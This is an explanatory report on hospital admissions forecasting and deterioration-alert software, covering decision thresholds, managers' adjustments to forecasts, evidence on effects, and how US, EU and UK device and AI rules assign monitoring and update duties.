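The 80% interval gives a better estimate of the chance that admissions will exceed capacity. If the possible numbers of admissions follow a normal distribution, 80% of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. The interval extends 10 admissions either side of the forecast, so one standard deviation is about 7.8 admissions. Capacity is 5 admissions above the forecast, or 0.64 standard deviations, so admissions would exceed capacity about 26% of the time.

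Whether 26% is enough depends on what preparing costs and what it saves. Let C be the cost of preparing, L the loss that preparing would avert if demand exceeded capacity, and p the chance that it does. Doing nothing costs p × L on average, so preparing is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If preparing costs C and averts a loss of 5C, the hospital should prepare whenever the chance of that loss is above 20%. Over 100 days with a 26% chance, preparing every time costs 100C, while never preparing costs 26 × 5C, or 130C, on average.

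On about 74 of those 100 days, the extra beds or nurses are not needed. Managers need to know this before they adopt the rule, otherwise they will abandon it after a few false alarms.

NHS England's tool shows users a 50% interval, which should contain half of all results, with a quarter falling above it. If a hospital's capacity is at or below the upper end of this interval, the chance of exceeding capacity is at least 25%, so a hospital with a 20% threshold should prepare. In this example the interval runs from about 55 to 65, so users can get the same answer from the screen as from the calculation.

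The result depends on the accuracy of both the forecast and the estimated loss. If the tool has the bias in the table above, the true centre is 63 and the chance of exceeding 65 is 40%. The loss is also easy to overstate. If opening extra beds averts only half the harm managers expected, because there are too few nurses to staff them, the threshold doubles to 40%. Hospitals will struggle to put a figure on how a cancelled hip operation compares with ten people on trolleys. But they already make that comparison each time they decide whether to escalate, and writing down a ratio at least lets others disagree with it.

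Capacity is uncertain too, because it depends on how many patients leave. If the capacity figure of 65 has a standard deviation of 5, the chance of running out of beds rises from 26% to about 30%. When Nottingham declared its incident, 208 patients who were fit to go home were still in its beds. Two days later about 180 were still there, which the trust said was over 100 more than it could manage with. Flu had added 46 inpatients in the preceding week. A perfect flu forecast would have given managers time to prepare, but faster discharges would have freed more beds than the extra flu patients filled.

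The level of forecast risk that triggers an action should depend on how disruptive the action is. Asking staff whether they could work an extra shift causes little disruption, so a 10% risk may be enough. Postponing cancer surgery should require a far higher risk and a fresh forecast nearer the day. A hospital could take minor steps two weeks ahead and leave disruptive ones until the forecast is more certain.

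### When managers change the forecast

Managers often have information that isn't in the model's data, such as news of a strike, a football final or a norovirus outbreak in a nearby care home, and it would be foolish to ignore it. But people also adjust forecasts because a number looks strange or because last winter was frightening.

The best-known evidence comes from outside health care. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where staff could overrule the software. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, but small ones often reduced it, perhaps because staff had a definite reason for the large ones and made the small ones just to do something. Upward adjustments helped much less often than downward ones, which the paper attributes to optimism about sales. Hospital managers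 may tend to lower forecasts instead, or may raise them out of caution, so the finding about direction might not apply to them.

A hospital can check whether managers' changes improve the forecast by saving the model's forecast, the manager's version, the reason for the change and the actual demand. After a few months, it can compare the mean absolute error of the two forecasts on the days when they differed. If adjustments for known events help and the others don't, the hospital can ask for a stated reason before anyone changes a forecast.

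Managers should also avoid adding a safety margin to the forecast. If a manager thinks 60 admissions are most likely but enters 66 to be safe, the chance of exceeding 65 appears to be 55% instead of 26%, assuming the same spread. The 20% threshold already reflects that running out of beds is much worse than preparing needlessly, so the manager has counted the danger twice. A coordination centre that received the figure of 66 could not tell whether the manager was being cautious or had new information. A manager who is worried about the consequences should lower the threshold instead, and one who has just heard that a ward is closing should lower the capacity.

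### Surges that never came

Confounding by intervention is a smaller problem for demand forecasts than for deterioration alerts. Opening ten beds does not change how many people catch flu, so the hospital can still compare the forecast with the number of patients who came.

Some responses to a forecast do change the count it predicts, though. Suppose the tool forecasts 72 admissions, and managers then treat 8 suitable patients in a same-day clinic, so that only 64 are admitted. The forecast looks 8 too high, even though 72 patients would have been admitted without the clinic. If the hospital logs such diversions, it can add the 8 back before it scores the forecast or refits the model. Attendances are a safer test than admissions, since fewer of the hospital's own decisions affect them. Waiting times are the least safe, because nearly everything managers do in response to a forecast is meant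 to change them.

When a hospital is full, its records can understate demand. If 70 people need a bed and only 65 get one before midnight, a hospital that counts patients as admitted when they reach the ward will record 65 admissions that day and add the other 5 to the next day's count. A model trained on these figures will learn that demand never goes much above capacity.

A hospital can't tell from one quiet day whether it was right to prepare. A better test is to look at all the days on which the forecast put the risk of demand exceeding capacity between 20% and 30%. If there were 40 such days, demand should have exceeded capacity on about 10. If it did so on only 2, the tool exaggerates the risk, and the hospital is paying for preparations it doesn't need.

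### Do better forecasts shorten waits?

Several studies have found that statistical forecasts are more accurate than the methods hospitals already use. *Can we accurately forecast non-elective bed occupancy and admissions in the NHS* tested a model at North Bristol NHS Trust that predicts admissions from past admissions, with the weather, holidays and day of the week as extra inputs. Its six-week forecasts were more accurate than the trust's own 95.6% of the time.

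The comparison covered only 29 January to 14 March 2020, according to HDR UK, which supported the researchers. It ended just before the pandemic completely changed emergency demand. The model was closer on almost every one of those roughly 46 days, but a manager can't tell from that how much closer it was. The forecasts of bed occupancy, which matter more for deciding whether to open a ward, tended to be less accurate than the overall forecast of admissions.

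At University College London Hospitals, King and colleagues' forecast of the beds needed within hours had a mean absolute error of 4.0 admissions, compared with 6.5 for a simple benchmark. A hospital could sensibly use this forecast to manage beds that afternoon and NHS England's tool to plan for the following week. Neither study measured whether patients waited less or suffered less harm.

The government claims in a press release that NHS England's tool is speeding up treatment. It cites praise from hospital managers but gives no figures for waiting times. The claim could be true, but with so few users in each organisation, any effect on national waiting times is probably too small to see.

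Evaluations of command centres come closer to showing what happens when a hospital acts on such information. A command centre puts the people who manage beds, transport and staffing in one room, with live data on screens. *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the one that Bradford Royal Infirmary opened in 2019. Mortality fell slightly at Bradford as the programme developed, but it also fell at a comparison site without a command centre. A separate analysis of the software alone found no effect on any of the study's safety measures.

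A companion study, *Impact of hospital command centre on patient flow and data quality* (2023), found no consistent improvement in how patients moved through the hospital. Patients saw a clinician up to about ten minutes sooner after arrival, but the time from treatment to the end of the consultation grew by more than 50 minutes in the later phases. The study period included the pandemic, which could have masked a benefit, and many records lacked the times needed for the analysis. Bradford's centre also mostly displayed current conditions, so its results are limited evidence about forecasts. They are still a reason not to assume that better information will shorten waits by itself, as the nurse leaders in Hu and colleagues' study often couldn't find the nurses they needed even with a reasonably accurate forecast.

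NHS England could test its tool's effect on waits, cancelled operations and deaths by training trusts in random order, much as SCREEN did with wards. NHS England already gives demonstrations to new and existing users, and most trusts have few users or none. For the test to detect an effect, the trusts trained first would need to use the forecasts noticeably more than those still waiting, so the training would have to cover what to do with a 26% risk as well as how to log in.

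## What do US, EU and UK rules require of developers and hospitals?

In the US, the EU and the UK, a tool that predicts a patient's deterioration and calls a response team is probably a medical device, but a forecast of tomorrow's total admissions is not. Most of the binding duties come with device status, including duties to monitor the tool and to get outside approval for updates, and nearly all of them fall on the developer.

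### Is a deterioration alert a device in the US?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but in 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
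2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's interpretation of the statute. Unlike the statute, the interpretation isn't binding, but a developer who ignores it risks enforcement. The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail Criterion 4, because the user probably won't have time to review the basis for the recommendation. It adds that automation bias gets worse when people have to act urgently.

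Legal commentators disagree about how much the FDA's clinical decision support guidance changed in January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the revisions more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the revisions are not a fundamental shift toward deregulation, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes them as incremental.

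Part of the confusion came from the guidance itself. The 6 January version removed most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed Criterion 3, but National Law Review reported that at least one such passage remained. The FDA deleted the leftover wording when it reissued the guidance on 29 January. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, confirms that time pressure no longer counts under Criterion 3 but still counts under Criterion 4. Software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, so software that issues urgent alerts is still a device.

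The more important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This could exempt many tools from enforcement, but not a ward alert that fails Criterion 4. Covington and Cooley are therefore closer to being right about deterioration scores.

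The guidance's examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a professional. Software that looks for deterioration in hourly pulse oximetry and heart rate readings is also a device, even if it takes the readings from the health record. So is a tool that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation.

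The FDA treats even a prediction of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as a device, which weakens any argument that a 12-hour warning, like the one Kaiser's programme aims for, leaves plenty of time for review. A developer's better argument is that Criterion 4 contains nothing about time. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a judge could disagree with the FDA.

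Criterion 1 is harder to apply. Under the guidance, routine vital signs taken at separate moments generally don't form a "pattern", but hourly readings do. A ward nurse's observations every four hours fall between these two cases. This uncertainty makes no practical difference to an alert that already fails Criterion 4.

None of this depends on whether a tool uses machine learning. The sepsis rule in the SCREEN trial used three signs and no learned model, but it would still fit the FDA's sepsis example. Read literally, that example would also cover many of the automatic alerts that hospitals have built on conventional early warning scores.

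### Which tools has the FDA cleared?

In 2024, the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through its "De Novo" route for new kinds of device. It also cleared eCART, the score that did best in the comparison by Edelson and colleagues. Earlier clearances include the WAVE Clinical Platform in 2018, which combines vital signs to warn of instability, and CLEWICU in 2021, for intensive care patients.

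Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, but no FDA clearance for it appears to be public. If the FDA's reading of the law is right, widely used alerts are uncleared medical devices. The agency has rarely acted against them. A hospital should ask its vendor which scores have clearance and why the vendor thinks the others don't need it.

Clearance does not necessarily mean that a trial has shown a device reduces deaths. Most devices, including eCART, go through the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

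### Who must oversee and monitor the tool in the US?

No federal rule requires a hospital to have a person review a deterioration alert before staff act on it. Criterion 4 gives developers a reason to make review possible, because meeting it helps their software avoid regulation, but it doesn't require hospitals to give staff time for that review. California's law protecting clinicians' independent judgement goes further than federal law on this point.

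The developer of a regulated device must handle complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, normally within 30 days. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, the hospital must report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must also report serious injuries to the manufacturer.

These duties begin when someone connects an injury with the tool, which is unlikely after a missed alert. Federal law does not generally require a developer or hospital to measure sensitivity at regular intervals, though the FDA can require this for a particular device.

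Hospitals that take Medicare patients must run a programme to measure and improve quality, but the rule doesn't mention algorithms. Since May 2025, a federal nondiscrimination rule has required hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. It doesn't require the tools to perform well overall.

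### Updates under a predetermined change control plan

A manufacturer usually needs a new 510(k) clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. Refitting a deterioration model will often be such a change. FDA guidance from 2017 exempts a change that only returns a device to its last cleared specification, which should cover many repairs and some rollbacks.

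In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA authorises the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. In guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts. The right-hand column of the table shows what each part might contain for a deterioration model.

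| Part of the plan | What it covers | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes, whether they apply everywhere or at single sites, and whether they are automatic | Refit the weights of the existing 16 inputs up to twice a year, for all hospitals at once, with a person approving each release |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, testing with acceptance limits, and how the update reaches users | Test on later patients from ten hospitals, reject the update if sensitivity may be below 55% or alerts exceed 12 per 100 stays, give notice and keep the old version ready |
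| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Fewer missed patients, against the risk that some groups lose alerts or that small losses accumulate |

Developers are better placed than single hospitals to do this testing because they can pool cases from several hospitals. If the new version's measured sensitivity is 60%, the developer needs about 370 deteriorations for the whole 95% interval to lie above the 55% limit. One hospital with 40 deteriorations a month would take about nine months to collect them, but ten such hospitals would take less than one month.

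The manufacturer still needs a new submission for changes outside the plan, such as extending the model from adults to children, or adding a continuous signal from bedside monitors if the plan covers only the existing inputs. If an update fails its acceptance limits, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The manufacturer generally can't rewrite the limits without going back to the FDA.

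A change control plan can still permit the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated if each update has to match only the last one. The law partly guards against this by requiring that a new product claiming equivalence to a device with such a plan be compared with the version from before the plan's changes. But this protects the baseline for new products, not the patients treated with the current version. The acceptance limits should therefore compare each update with the original version and the best later one, as well as the last one.

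The plan also does not give the hospital a say in updates. The FDA can require the manufacturer to notify users if the device does not work as intended under the plan, but a hospital that wants to be able to delay an update needs that right in its contract.

### The federal transparency rule that ends in December

To take part fully in Medicare's programmes, hospitals need electronic health record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Since January 2025, ONC's rules have required certified software that supplies a predictive tool to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, called "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule change, these include the tool's funding, training data, validation, performance and monitoring plan. The developer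 must also manage the tool's risks.

ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the duty covers any predictive tool the developer supplies as part of the certified product, including tools made by other companies. This makes the duty particularly useful for the Deterioration Index and similar scores, since most hospitals with predictive models get at least some of them from their record vendor.

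Both requirements end on 28 December 2026. HTI-5, the fifth rule in ONC's series, removes the source attributes and the risk management duties, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. It also ends the requirement for developers to submit plans for testing their products in real use. The rest of the rule is milder than ONC proposed, removing 14 of 60 certification criteria instead of 34.

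ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had urged clinicians to ask their managers and vendors to "show me the source attributes!"

A committee deciding whether to buy the tool needs a description of its training data, so the point about clinicians is largely irrelevant, even though it is believable that a nurse with a deteriorating patient has no use for one. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, some for this reason. The American Hospital Association, which represents many of the buyers, asked ONC to keep the criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

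ONC's reliance on the FDA is the weaker part of its case. It would be justified if the FDA reviewed the scores that come with record software, but hospitals have used some of these scores for years without any public sign of clearance. Nonalgorithmic claims that no federal rule now requires developers to keep monitoring a deployed tool. This is roughly right for uncleared scores but overstated for cleared devices, whose developers must still investigate complaints and report injuries.

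Hospitals can ask for the same information by contract. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises providers to review their agreements, and reports commenters' fears that developers will charge extra for what certification used to guarantee. ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings rather than cut prices. The government could propose its next rule before the end of 2026, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

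### Two routes to "high-risk" in the EU

The EU has two relevant laws, but only the Medical Device Regulation fully applies to these tools so far. It has applied since 2021 and covers software that a manufacturer intends for the diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment of disease in individual patients. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, and in class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A deterioration score probably belongs in one of the two higher classes. For all three classes, a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state designates) must assess the product before it goes on sale.

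The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A patient tool can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The duties start on a different date for each, and a 2026 amendment postponed both dates.

| | Medical device | Emergency triage |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 6(1) and Annex I | Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 5(d) |
| Typical tool | Ward deterioration score that needs a notified body | Software that ranks patients arriving at an emergency department |
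| High-risk duties start | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Who assesses it before sale | Notified body | The developer, unless it is also a device that needs a notified body |
| Extra duties for the hospital | None specific to this route | Tell patients about the system's use, and in most cases assess its effect on fundamental rights |

Much triage software is also a medical device, so it falls into both categories. The Act does not clearly postpone the triage duties for such software, so a cautious developer would prepare to meet them by December 2027.

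It is less clear whether a ward score used to call a response team counts as triage, a term the EU AI Act doesn't define. The score helps decide who gets urgent care first, but the same point in Annex III deals with emergency calls and the dispatch of ambulances, police and firefighters. The medical-device route fits more naturally. A developer who accepts that its tool performs triage can't easily claim the exemption for low-risk uses, because the exemption excludes systems that profile individuals, and predicting a person's health is profiling.

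Some scores may not count as "AI" under the Act. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 include linear and logistic regression among established methods that can fall outside the definition. That passage is about mathematical optimisation, though, and elsewhere the guidelines treat learning from labelled examples as typical AI. The Deterioration Index uses a form of logistic regression, so whether it counts as AI is debatable. It would be odd if the Act imposed different duties for two scores with the same purpose and the same failures because one used an older formula. The Medical Device Regulation would cover both.

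If a system is already on the market when the duties start, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. This could give developers a reason to delay a needed redesign. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

### What Articles 14, 26 and 72 require

Article 14 requires the developer to build a system that people can oversee. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system. For a deterioration score, this would mean at least showing which inputs drove the score and how old they are, and providing a way to turn it off.

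Article 26 covers the hospital, which the Act calls a deployer. The hospital must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- follow the developer's instructions, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system according to those instructions
- suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities if it may present a risk
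- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

This comes close to the conditions for meaningful review that van de Sande and colleagues proposed. But the Act sets no minimum review time per alert, so a hospital could assign a competent nurse 120 alerts a shift and claim to comply. An inspector would have to decide whether that counts as "support". The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for a hospital that has to pool a year of data to check how the tool performs for a small group of patients.

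Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan. The data can come from hospitals or other sources. This is the clearest duty to monitor for drift in any of the three jurisdictions. A weakness is that the developer also writes the instructions that define the hospital's share of the monitoring. If the instructions require only error reports, the hospital has little to do, and the developer may never learn which unflagged patients deteriorated.

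Until those dates, developers must follow the Medical Device Regulation, which already requires them to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents. The regulation only tells member states to encourage hospitals and clinicians to report incidents, although national law may require more. A hospital that builds its own device for internal use must review experience from clinical use and correct problems. It can avoid review by a notified body only if it meets several conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs.

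A notified body must approve changes to a higher-class device that could affect its safety or performance. The AI Act will also require a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, changes that the developer specified in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This resembles the American plan, but the EU has much less guidance on what developers should specify.

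These rules may change again before they take effect. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties would not apply directly. Those duties would apply only if later measures added them to device law. If the EU adopts this, developers of deterioration scores might not have to follow Articles 14 and 72 in August 2028, and hospitals might not have to follow Article 26.

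### United Kingdom: device law and the NHS safety standards

Great Britain regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them. The British rules still follow older EU law and put much software in class I, where the manufacturer declares its own compliance and registers the product. Software that monitors vital functions can fall into a higher class, which requires approval from an outside body. A score that calculates risk from values in the patient's record could fall into class I or a higher class, depending on how the manufacturer describes its purpose.

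Since 16 June 2025, newer rules on monitoring have required manufacturers in Great Britain to run a documented surveillance system for each device and look for trends in incidents. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died or unexpectedly suffered a serious decline in health. These duties also apply to class I devices, including self-declared scores.

England already requires more of hospitals than the US or the EU does. Two NHS clinical safety standards, which NHS England treats as mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, cover health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. It must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case explaining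 why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Under DCB0160, a hospital might record the hazard "score stays low because observations are late" and list scheduled observation rounds and calls from worried staff as controls. If it later cuts the observation rounds, it has to reassess the hazard. The standard doesn't require a person to review each alert, but a hospital that relies on such a review in its safety case has to keep it working. This is a sensible way to regulate oversight because it starts from what could go wrong on a particular ward. However, neither DCB0160 nor DCB0129, its counterpart for developers, sets a minimum sensitivity or a schedule for measuring it, and a safety officer who covers dozens of systems may revisit the safety case only when the software changes.

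NHS England has been reviewing both standards. Until a replacement takes effect, hospitals and suppliers should keep following the current ones.

A manufacturer needs outside approval for an update only if the device's class already required outside approval. A manufacturer that refits a class I score therefore assesses the change without outside review. The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published joint principles for predetermined change control plans in 2023, but these are not legally binding. The MHRA plans to move more software into classes that need outside assessment and to add change control plans to British rules, but neither change is in force yet. In September 2025 it also set up a National Commission to recommend a new framework for AI in health care, with publication planned for 2026.

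### A deterioration score in routine use

The table uses the example of a deterioration score that a vendor sells as a regulated device and that triggers a call to the response team at a fixed threshold. It covers current law, before the AI Act's high-risk rules start, and shows who has a duty when something changes.

| Event | US | EU | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor refits the model | New FDA submission if the change is significant, unless the plan covers it | Notified body approves changes that could affect safety | Outside body for higher classes, none for class I |
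| Hospital moves the threshold within the vendor's range | No outside approval | No outside approval | Hospital updates its safety case |
| Hospital recalibrates the score itself | Unclear, but could count as remanufacturing the device | Hospital may take on the manufacturer's duties | Hospital updates its safety case, and may take on manufacturer's duties |
| Sensitivity falls slowly and nobody reports harm | No clear duty to measure it | Vendor must monitor, hospital has no clear duty to supply outcomes | Vendor must monitor, hospital must manage known hazards |
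| Patient dies after a missed alert | Hospital and vendor report, if they recognise the link | Vendor reports, hospital follows national law | Vendor reports, hospital records the incident |

The most serious gap is in detecting a slow fall in sensitivity, because the law puts most of the duty to monitor on the vendor, while the hospital holds the records that would reveal missed patients. The hospital can pass on every complaint without calculating the model's sensitivity, so the vendor can collect complaints for years without learning that the model misses half of deteriorating patients.

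A hospital that recalibrates a tool, for example by using a formula to correct scores that are too high, may take on legal duties it would not have had if it had left the scores uncorrected. The safest course is to ask the vendor to include local recalibration, within stated limits, in the product's authorised design.

### A forecast of total admissions

Far fewer rules apply to an aggregate admissions forecast. In the US, a separate part of the 2016 law excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, and lists admissions and business analytics as examples. The nondiscrimination rule on decision-support tools is also unlikely to apply, because the government's commentary says the rule does not cover tools for staffing and facilities management.

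In the EU, such a forecast isn't a medical device because it has no medical purpose for an individual patient. It also isn't among the AI Act's listed high-risk uses. The Act does treat allocating work based on people's behaviour or personal traits as high-risk, so the software would be high-risk if it also chose which nurses to call in on that basis.

The rules in England are less clear. NHS England's guidance applies the two safety standards to software that influences direct care in real time or close to it. NHS England says its admissions tool does not affect individual patients' care. If so, the tool would fall outside the standards, but NHS England's own list of risks contradicts that claim. English hospitals also have a general legal duty to assess, monitor and reduce risks to patients. That duty presumably covers a bad forecast that leaves a ward short of nurses, but it does not make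 anyone specifically responsible for checking forecasts.

The hardest tools to classify can serve both planning and triage. King and colleagues' model, for example, forecasts demand for beds from individual patients' chances of admission. If bed managers see only the total, it is a planning tool. If the screen also lists each patient's probability and doctors start using the list to decide whom to see first, the same model begins to look like a triage tool. Regulators rely heavily on the developer's stated purpose, so the developer should say whether staff may use the individual probabilities, and the hospital should check whether they do.

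No US, EU or UK rule written specifically for forecasts that give only a total, such as daily admissions, requires anyone to measure their error, approve a refit or tell hospitals when they get worse. A forecast could be three admissions too low every day for a whole winter without the developer or the hospital breaking any such rule.
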